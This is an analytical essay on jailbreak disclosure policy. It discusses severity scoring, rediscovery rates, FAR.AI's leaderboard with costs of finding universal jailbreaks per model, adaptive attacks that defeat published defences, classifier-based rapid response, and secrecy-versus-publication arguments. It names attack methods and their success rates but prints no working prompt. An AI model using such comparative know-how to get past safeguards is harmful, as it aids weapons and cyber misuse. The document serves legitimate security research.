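| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
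| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The gain and scope scores make up a jailbreak's severity, and the other two scores make up its likelihood. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new cannot get a high rating just because it is easy to use. A zero means that the vendor can handle the finding under its ordinary policies, not that it should ignore it.

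In Tom's Hardware's account, scope counts kinds of cyber work, as breadth does in Anthropic's draft. Kumari describes scope as how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is. Neither account mentions points for the number of models or vendors affected, although the Forum intends its ratings for use across vendors. Ferreira notes that the Forum's text strongly resembles Anthropic's draft and that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but found no confirmation that Anthropic had shaped the text.

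Another scale does count models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.3 R + 0.3 F)

where V and M are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak defeats, R is the share of subjects to which a user can redirect it, and F is the average fidelity of its answers. 0DIN's worked example has a jailbreak that defeats three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95. If the same jailbreak worked on one model from one vendor, it would score 5.05, and if it worked on all of them, 8.4.

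This formula's score rises steadily with every additional vendor, but the attacker's gain does not. The formula also ignores what other tools offer, so a jailbreak that yields only public information could score very high. It is a poor measure of attackers' gain, but it gives a rough idea of how many companies have something to fix. A finder could reasonably report a gain score and the number of affected vendors separately.

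The standard score in software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber says that CVSS does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system, and that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have similar gaps. It also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models are rated, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards.

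### Can a jailbreak that works everywhere score low everywhere?

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with what attackers can get elsewhere, which may include rival vendors' models. This could make the ratings circular. Suppose three vendors' models score 90, 88 and 85 on an attack task, and an attacker without a jailbreak can score at most 60. One jailbreak works on all three models, and each vendor rates it separately.

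| Vendor | Its model, jailbroken | Gain if rivals' jailbroken models count as available | Gain over what needs no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| C | 85 | 0 | 25 |

If each vendor counts the others' jailbroken models as existing tools, two of them find that the jailbreak gives attackers no gain, and the third finds almost none. Transfer would then lower every vendor's rating, and each could call the jailbreak informational and leave it unfixed, even though attackers would still have a gain of 30.

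The low ratings are partly right. If vendor A alone fixed its model, the attacker would switch to B's and lose only 2 points, so A's repair would achieve little by itself. But if all three vendors fixed their models, she would lose 30 points. An assessor should therefore treat a jailbreak that transfers as one finding and measure what attackers would lose if every affected vendor blocked it.

It is unclear whether the published scales allow the circular reading. Anthropic's draft lists "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools, which suggests that equally strong rivals don't count, but it does not specify whether a weaker model must give the help without a jailbreak. Ferreira explains the Forum's zero as no improvement on what existing models or tools can do "right off the bat", which would exclude models that need a jailbreak. But in his example of a zero, help with flooding a website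 with traffic, he counts "other LLMs with fewer safeguards" among the alternatives, and that could mean models that are merely easy to jailbreak. The industry had noticed the general difficulty by June 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called its "baselining challenge" an open question that common practices across companies might help to resolve.

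The distinction matters for Grok 4.5, which has a universal jailbreak available for about $58. An assessor might count everything Grok can do as already available to attackers, which may be accurate at the time. But poor safeguards at one company would then lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company, and those ratings would all need to rise if xAI fixed its model. A vendor's own older models create a milder form of the problem, because a company that has already released an ability without safeguards can count a later jailbreak that unlocks the same ability as no gain for attackers. An assessor can address this by listing each model used for comparison and stating whether it needed a jailbreak.

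### Rediscovery

Keeping a jailbreak confidential limits attackers' gain only until one of them independently finds it or something just as good. Researchers have measured how often this happens with software flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15% to 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found a much lower rate in a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when the exploits' owners acquired them. Outsiders found and disclosed roughly 5.7% of those flaws per year.

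The studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate discoveries in public records, which cover a few products that many people search for flaws. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public, so they missed any attacker who found a flaw and kept it secret. The true rediscovery rate for their collection was therefore probably higher than the rate they reported.

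Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for jailbreaks, but there are signs that people can find similar jailbreaks independently. Barton-Cooper's template began as a safety research prompt for making models produce realistic transcripts of AI misbehaviour, and it needed only minor changes to become a universal jailbreak. The features that made it effective had been ordinary engineering choices. FAR.AI's search, which combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques at random with no human guidance, is stronger evidence. Its 1,000 combinations yielded 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, someone trying 50 random combinations would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one on Grok and a 60% chance on Gemini. When experts chose the combinations, 500 attempts yielded 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

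These numbers don't measure rediscovery in the software sense, because two people searching Grok could easily find different jailbreaks among the 448 that FAR.AI found in total. This hardly matters to an attacker, who can use any jailbreak that unlocks the same help. Keeping one more jailbreak of Grok or Gemini secret therefore protects very little. Criminals are also looking for jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used them.

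But the same 1,500 attempts failed on the best-protected models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that simple combinations of known techniques rarely work there. Less obvious methods may still work, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Fewer people could probably find such a jailbreak quickly than one for a less protected model, and it also gives access to the most capable help.

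Transfer can make even that jailbreak easier to rediscover, because someone could find it on a weaker model and then use it on Fable 5. But she might not realise that it works there. On Grok it would be one of hundreds that work, and she would have to try them on Fable 5 to learn which one transfers. Anthropic's monitoring might detect those attempts.

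## Published attacks as shared training and test data

Both defenders and attackers can use a published jailbreak. Any vendor can add it to its model's safety training so that the model learns to refuse requests that use it. The vendor can also train a classifier to detect the jailbreak and its variants, or test each new release against it.

Safety training takes the longest, because it changes the model itself and the vendor then has to check that ordinary answers have not become worse. But its protection comes with every copy of the model, including those people download later. The vendor can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, but the classifier protects only the products that run it. Testing shows the vendor where a new version has improved and where it has not, but does not fix anything by itself. For example, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same expert-chosen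 attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5, for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. The number of universal jailbreaks for biological requests fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for chemical, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests stayed about the same or rose.

A new test can be ready within days. A paper on the verse attack appeared around 19 November 2025, and customers of F5, which sells AI security products, began asking about it a few days later. By then, according to F5, its automated research agents had found the paper, extracted the attack's pattern and evaluated it.

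Transfer is what makes one publication useful to many vendors. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15–50% of the attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions also worked on other models. At those rates, a vendor that obtained 100 attacks made on its competitors' models would find between 15 and 50 that worked on its own. (The competitions tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, so the rates for weapons requests may differ.)

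A published attack that fails on a vendor's model can still be useful to the vendor. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to do poorly because vendors block widely circulated text, but they found that the ideas behind those prompts still worked in new versions they wrote. A vendor should therefore adapt a published prompt to its own model, as an attacker would, before deciding that it has nothing to fix.

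### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much protection a defender can get from very few examples. The researchers gave each defence a small number of successful attacks from each of six known jailbreak strategies, including many-shot prompting, gradual escalation and requests in code. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the style of an example but changing the harmful request, a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. Each defence learned from the examples, the imitations and a collection of harmless questions.

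The researchers then tried new attacks that either used the same strategies on other harmful requests or used variants the defence had never seen, such as a different code. They tested five defences in front of three models from different developers: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

The best defence was to retrain Llama Guard 2, a small open-weight classifier that reads a prompt before the main model does. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar kind of attack and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. If an attack had worked half the time, those reductions would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%. Another defence, which had a language model write text patterns for filtering prompts, also did well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on the variants.

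Most of this benefit depended on the imitations. When the classifier learned from the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both kinds. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% did. It mattered less how capable the model writing the imitations was. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced the remaining successes by about 40%, and some of the upgrades in between brought no improvement. A vendor may therefore be able to produce the prompts it needs from one working example, so a finder doesn't need to supply a large collection.

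The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless questions than before. Peng and colleagues note that the test may understate the increase, because its harmless questions came from the same collection as those in the training data. The increase may be larger in practice, since the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

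Rapid response works only if someone notices the jailbreak before it does serious harm. Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that a vendor can recognise harmful answers after sending them to users, even though it failed to block them. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a repair the next day would be too late. The researchers expect rapid response to work better against projects that need many exchanges with a jailbroken model, because the vendor then has time to act.

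### Attackers who adapt to the repair

The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance, and nobody in the experiment tried to find a way around the retrained classifier, whereas real attackers would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

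Some newer commercial models are less fragile under this kind of pressure. VentureBeat reports results from Gray Swan's adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. When the model worked as a coding agent, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. When it operated a computer with extended thinking on, none succeeded, even with 200 attempts. Testing each attack only once would have made both settings look fairly safe.

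A conversation also lets the attacker adapt. In Cisco's test of 15 closed models, the success rates of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). A vendor that trains on published prompts and then tests with similar ones may therefore learn little about how well its model resists an attacker who adapts to its replies.

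Blocking known attacks still has some value even if a skilled person can get past the block. Timm and colleagues point out that adaptive methods take substantially more resources than fixed prompts, because the attacker has to search against the live model. During the search, the attacker also sends the vendor many suspicious messages. An attacker who could have pasted in a public prompt now needs time, skill and an account that survives the vendor's monitoring, which probably stops more amateurs than professionals.

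### Trying a prompt on a small model first

A classifier that reads only the prompt can miss an attack that looks harmless until a model answers it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 2, without retraining, caught only 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN, an automated attack method, had made for Llama 3 70B. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it can't block the answer until the main model has written all of it.

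Cai and colleagues propose using transfer to avoid this delay. Their system first sends the prompt to very small "draft" models, which quickly write several answers each. An existing classifier then checks the prompt together with these drafts. If it finds them harmful, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the main model. The drafts can be poor answers as long as they reveal what the prompt is meant to obtain.

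To test whether jailbreaks transfer from larger models to smaller ones, the researchers used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to create 30,000 prompts against three larger models, then tried them on six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts at clearly different rates, which is enough to detect jailbreaks.

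The system reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks for GCG and AutoDAN by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with the classifier reading the main model's finished answer. Its response time for Llama 3 70B was also 97% lower than when the classifier read the finished answer. All three arrangements handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. However, the 17.4% average has a standard deviation of 44.7 points, so the system probably missed more jailbreaks than the classifier reading the finished answer in some tests.

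With this defence, a vendor could block a jailbreak that nobody has reported, as long as it also works on the draft models. The plain-language attacks that work best on current flagships may not. Bisconti and colleagues suspected that smaller models refused more of their poems because they did not understand them, and a draft model that does not understand a poem will produce nothing suspicious. The 32.4% figure also leaves out PAIR, the method in the study whose prompts most resemble ordinary language. An attacker who knew which draft models a vendor used could also look for prompts that work only on the larger model.

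### From public collections to private tests

Early jailbreak studies were hard to compare because each research team chose its own harmful requests and its own judge. Two shared resources from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, addressed this. HarmBench provided a standard set of harmful requests, implementations of many attacks and a classifier to judge the answers. JailbreakBench added an open archive of the attack prompts themselves, so that other researchers could rerun them. Sharing such material saved later teams a lot of work. Peng and colleagues, for example, took their harmful requests from the 2023 suffix study, their attack code from a public toolkit and their judge from JailbreakBench.

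Public collections age quickly, though. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models on 1,000 human-written prompts until the company retired it in January 2025. Its newer collection, *Fortress*, has more than 1,010 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. The experts developed them against a balanced mix of leading models. A set developed against one vendor's model would tend to make that vendor look worse than the others.

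Fortress also pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. A model's risk score is the average share of the harmful details on the judges' checklist that its answers contain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13% but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74% and refused only 0.5%. A vendor that trained on published attacks and measured only the drop in harmful answers could make its model refuse too many harmless prompts without noticing.

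Once a test is public, vendors can overfit to it. A vendor might train on the test prompts deliberately, or collect them by accident with other web text. In either case the model learns to refuse those particular prompts, and its score improves more than its security does. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, try to detect this by rewriting harmful tasks from an established test in styles borrowed from the humanities, while keeping the same intent. If a model refuses the familiar version but answers the rewritten one, it has learned to recognise the form of the request better than its purpose. F5 reproduces a chart from a separate study comparing guard models' performance on public test prompts with their performance on private or new ones. F5 recommends that any risk assessment prioritise testing guard models on prompts they have not seen.

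The usual remedy is to keep some prompts private. Scale AI published 500 of the Fortress prompts and also uses a private set. Gray Swan goes further and keeps the benchmark items for its Frontier Hazard Tracker private so that they stay out of training data. By early December 2026, the tracker had reports on 78 models, and its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models. In the biological test, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of breaking those of Gemini 4 Neon.

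Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions with prizes. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Since the participants invent new attacks in each round, a vendor can't get a good result just by blocking the previous round's attacks.

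Public prompts can be used as training data, but private prompts make a better test. A vendor that scores badly on a private test learns that it has a problem but doesn't get the examples it would need to train a classifier. It is sensible to publish part of a collection for training and keep the rest for testing, as Scale AI does, although vendors can also share training examples privately.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

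In July 2026 FAR.AI tested how well leading vendors had defended against techniques that were mostly public. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. They rewrote most of these in a general form that could carry any harmful request. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, which is too many to run.

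The researchers therefore drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. They ran all 1,500 against each of four flagship models through the vendors' APIs. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated combinations in stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. Those that passed were tested on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least three quarters.

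| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-chosen combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert had not tuned their combinations to any particular model. Across the two vulnerable models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert-chosen attacks had a correlation of 0.93. Expertise therefore mostly raised success rates where random search already worked, rather than uncovering a different kind of weakness. Some techniques helped on both models and in all domains, while the effect of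 others varied by model and domain.

The cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and picks combinations at random. They are meant for comparing models and are not market prices. For cyber requests alone, the estimate for Grok was $24.

A test of 1,000 random combinations found no universal jailbreaks for the two robust models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Among 100 million combinations, there could be anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

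When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the automatic judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate enough for an attacker to use. They also left out all adaptive methods, which they expect to work best against the models that resisted every attack tested.

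FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a model meets if no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of these types reliably gets it to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Failing the standard shows that the vendor has not adopted defences that competitors already use and have publicly described, but a model that meets it is not necessarily secure. Timm and colleagues recommend that vendors meet the standard with several independent layers of defence, including filters on prompts and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the vendor's instructions. They also advise vendors to test combinations of techniques and to turn each new jailbreak into a template for later tests.

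FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release. The July edition predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4. F5 (2026) found similar results for two of the leaderboard's models in August, when it added sixteen models to its own security ranking. Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### How much did publication help?

The leaderboard shows that publication alone does not protect a vendor's users. Google's and xAI's models still failed against hundreds of combinations of mostly public techniques, even though both companies could read the same papers and forums as everyone else and their competitors had publicly described working defences. Someone who publishes a jailbreak so that vendors will fix it should therefore expect that some will not, at least for a while, and that attackers can use it on those vendors' models in the meantime.

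It is much harder to say whether publication helped Anthropic and OpenAI. Both may have trained their models and classifiers on the public techniques that FAR.AI later used. If so, the leaderboard partly measures how well they did that. But Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Davies also says that his team at the UK AI Security Institute privately found attacks on both companies' models and helped to fix them, so some of the most useful attacks may never have been public.

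Better models are a less likely explanation. In Davies's data, scores on general capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gives the rise of reasoning as one reason for his growing optimism about defences. Reasoning probably helps, but it can't explain the gap on the leaderboard, because FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings and still jailbroke them.

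A different experiment could separate these causes by testing two groups of techniques that work equally well on undefended models, one published and the other secret. If a vendor's current model blocked the published techniques much more often, the vendor probably learned from publication. If it blocked both groups about equally, general improvements in its safeguards would be a better explanation. FAR.AI's collection includes a few unpublished techniques, but the leaderboard does not compare them with the public ones in this way.

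### Copies that nobody can recall

Publication helps least with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro found that one fixed jailbreak text worked for many harmful requests, so even an unskilled person could reuse it. DeepSeek can train its next model to refuse requests that use the text, but the text will keep working on existing copies indefinitely.

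FAR.AI's own work shows how useful such a copy can be. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write candidate harmful requests for the leaderboard and the sample answers from which they built their scoring guides. They used open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers can still benefit from a published attack. They can put a classifier in front of the model and retrain the classifier as new attacks appear, which the model's developer cannot do for them. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says, in a report by iAfrica, that companies hosting such a model want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in. An attacker who runs a private copy will leave the classifier out. Publishing a jailbreak that works on both closed and open-weight models can therefore lead to repairs on the closed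 models and safer hosted products, but attackers can still use it on every old copy of the open-weight models.

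## Weighing attackers' gain against defenders' gain

A published jailbreak can help vendors block an attack and help attackers carry one out. People in other fields have long asked whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more. Two general answers, one about AI research and one about computer security, are a useful starting point for jailbreaks.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 to limit misuse. Researchers who preferred full release borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders need to study the threat, and that secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often hold for software flaws but may fail elsewhere. Their framework compares how much a publication helps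 attackers with how much it helps defenders. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a finding can be worth publishing even if it makes misuse somewhat easier.

### Would attackers get the jailbreak anyway, and could they use it?

Publication adds little to misuse if attackers would have found the jailbreak themselves or got it from each other. Judging by FAR.AI's search costs, attackers are likely to find jailbreaks for weakly protected models themselves, but much less likely to find them for the best-protected ones. Sharing is common. *Blind Compliance* (2026), an analysis of one persona jailbreak, describes jailbreaks as freely available in jailbreaking communities but little studied outside them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking.

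Transfer complicates this factor because an attacker who already has a prompt may not know that it also works on a current flagship model. Publishing the list of affected models would then give her new information, even if the prompt had circulated for months.

Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could make the same excuse. They suggest that a researcher ask which decision she would want the whole field to make.

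Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If a paper gives a complete prompt that transfers unchanged, this range includes almost anyone who can copy and paste. The range is narrower if the paper only describes the technique in general terms.

A government laboratory may gain nothing from a published jailbreak because it already has a better one. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by such cases, because the publication could matter to the many wrongdoers who are less capable. But those people may lack other things they need. Someone with instructions for a chemical weapon still has to obtain and handle the materials, whereas working attack code may be most of what a cybercriminal lacks.

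### Could defenders act on it?

To assess the defenders' gain, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it would spread. Software flaws generally have effective solutions that spread easily, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it by automatic update.

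Their contrasting example is a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

Jailbreaks fall between these cases. The vendor of a closed model can deliver an imperfect fix to every user at once. Copies of an open-weight model are more like the locks, except that the person who would have to replace a copy may be the attacker, who has no reason to do so.

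Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a vendor can repair its own product. Their conclusion is therefore probably too pessimistic about jailbreaks of closed models, though it may be right about those of open-weight models.

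How much defenders learn from a published jailbreak depends on what is new about it. Every large vendor knows that jailbreaks exist, so another example has little value as a warning. The ICLR Blogposts article *do not write jailbreak papers* distinguishes work that uncovers a new vulnerability, which helps people understand how security fails, from work that only improves an attack on a known one. Large vendors also employ experts who might have found the jailbreak themselves. A small company running an open-weight model for its customers probably would not have found it, so it may learn more from the publication, but it has fewer people to act on it.

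### Swire on secrecy

The legal scholar Peter Swire started from two contradictory sayings, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships". His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. This gives four cases, listed below with a jailbreak that would fit each.

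| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A jailbreak that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | One that attackers already trade but several vendors have never tested |
| Military | High | Low | A new one that works mainly on downloaded open-weight models |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new one that works on several closed flagships |
| Public domain | Low | Low | An old one that obtains only what a web search would |

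A new jailbreak that transfers between flagships belongs in the information-sharing row, where the finder has the most to gain by telling defenders but not attackers. Whether she can do so depends on who the defenders are. Swire concluded that secrecy suits the military because it can verify who its defenders are and order them to act. Disclosure helps more when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no authority to make them adopt a defence. A finder can write privately to five large vendors, but not to every company that runs a copy of an affected open-weight model, and she cannot order either group to adopt a defence.

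In an early draft of *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) also explains why secrecy fails so often in computing, comparing a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next ones walk around it and can tell their friends where it is. Computer attackers can usually try again and again with little effort, so they soon learn where the defences are. A secret can last longer on a closed flagship model, because jailbreakers can't make repeated attempts as freely as they can on open-weight models.

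A vendor can recover some of its advantage over attackers by changing its classifiers without notice, because attackers then have to learn the defences again. Its monitoring for misuse can keep working because attackers, like trespassers passing a hidden camera, may not learn that it exists. The details of how the vendor detects a jailbreak may therefore deserve secrecy even after the jailbreak is public.

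How much attackers already know is hard to estimate. Swire's draft compared the search for flaws to the stock market, where information spreads quickly. The blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) questioned this comparison. In a reply on the blog, Swire agreed that an investor needs better information than everyone else to beat the market, while a hacker may need only enough to get started. He wrote that the more this is true, the less reason there is to keep flaws secret. It is probably true of jailbreakers, who can try variants until one works.

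### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication argue that secrecy hides jailbreaks from defenders more reliably than from attackers. Attackers trade methods in communities that many defenders never visit. No one who finds a jailbreak has a complete list of the people who need to know about it, which would include small vendors, companies that host open-weight models, developers who build products on those models, and academics who might design better safeguards.

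*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also argues from the history of computer security, where papers describing attacks were once controversial and are now routine. It holds that a vulnerability exists in the system whether or not anyone writes about it, and that publication promotes better design. *Blind Compliance* reproduced the jailbreak it analysed because the researchers judged that this was more likely to give security researchers new ideas than to spread the jailbreak.

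Secret jailbreaks may also be more dangerous than they look. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* is a blog post with a simple model of an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every h months, while the value of using it grows by its starting amount every τ months. The expected value of waiting t months is then

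2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

which is highest at t = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from a recent estimate of how fast models improve. If the jailbreak has a half-life of three months, the attacker should use it at once. If it has a half-life of 12 months, she should wait about 13 months. The post gives no evidence that attackers really plan this way, but if they do, the absence of visible misuse does not show that nobody has the jailbreak. Publication would prompt vendors to block it before the attackers' preferred moment.

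### The case for restricting

Opponents of publication argue that attackers can act faster than vendors. An attacker can paste in a published prompt within minutes, while vendors need days or months to block it. Attackers can keep using the prompt until the slowest vendor has blocked it, and each additional model that the jailbreak works on may add a slower vendor. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a finder who has kept quiet can still publish later.

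On this view, private warnings give vendors nearly all the benefit of publication. They also work against jailbreaks that attackers have kept secret, because a vendor that quietly fixes the flaw makes the attacker's jailbreak useless without revealing it to anyone else.

Some evidence from software suggests that a private head start works. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave a few large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. Those firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk also found that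 the restricted release left firms in different countries unequally protected. A vendor that nobody warns about a jailbreak is in a similar position to the firms without access, although a report of one jailbreak is not the same as access to a tool for finding flaws.

Supporters of publication and of restriction therefore disagree mostly about facts. If the finder can reach the defenders who matter and they act on private reports, publication adds mainly to attackers' gain. Otherwise, the case for restriction is much weaker.

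### The case for deciding each time

A third group holds that the answer depends on the jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, recommend that decisions about releasing test material consider a weakness's severity, transferability, scalability, patchability and possible later consequences. They consider the risk especially significant when an attack transfers or works on open-weight models. They judged their own material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm.

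The most useful of these considerations are how much capability attackers gain and whether vendors can fix the problem. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can be made public even if nobody can fix it. If attackers gain a lot and vendors can block the jailbreak, it makes sense to notify them privately before publishing. If nobody can block such a jailbreak, publishing the prompt mainly helps attackers, although a description of the weakness might still help researchers.

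Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions under which coordinated disclosure of software flaws works: attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before they rediscover it, and turning the released patch into an attack takes longer than installing it. They argue that AI is weakening all three. The last condition is easier to meet for jailbreaks of closed models, because the vendor changes its own servers and gives attackers no patch to examine. Rediscovery is the greater worry, because even the slowest vendor that the finder hopes will act has to fix the jailbreak before attackers rediscover it.

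Researchers who decide case by case can reach very different answers about disclosure. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a new class of attacks on leading safeguards. At least six weeks before publication, its researchers told the two companies whose safeguards they had tested, and both companies reproduced the attack and began work on countermeasures. The researchers then published because they thought defenders needed to learn that checking single conversations was not enough and that they should monitor many together. *ADVERSA* withheld its exact prompts but notified no vendor, since the general techniques were already public. That reasoning overlooks transfer, because a vendor may know that a technique exists without knowing that it works on its newest model.

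The weakness of this approach is that the finder has to estimate the gain and the fix herself, and she may want the credit for publishing. If she writes her estimates down as numbers, other people can at least challenge them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A jailbreak works on models from three vendors, A, B and C. Their models are worth 10, 8 and 5 to an attacker, who can get help worth 4 without any jailbreak. Vendor A fixes the jailbreak 7 days after learning of it, and B takes 30 days. C still hasn't fixed it after 180 days, when the count stops.

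Each day, the attacker uses the best model that is still vulnerable, so her gain for that day is the model's value minus 4. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers have A's model for 7 days, then B's for 23, then C's for 150:

7 × 6 + 23 × 4 + 150 × 1 = 284

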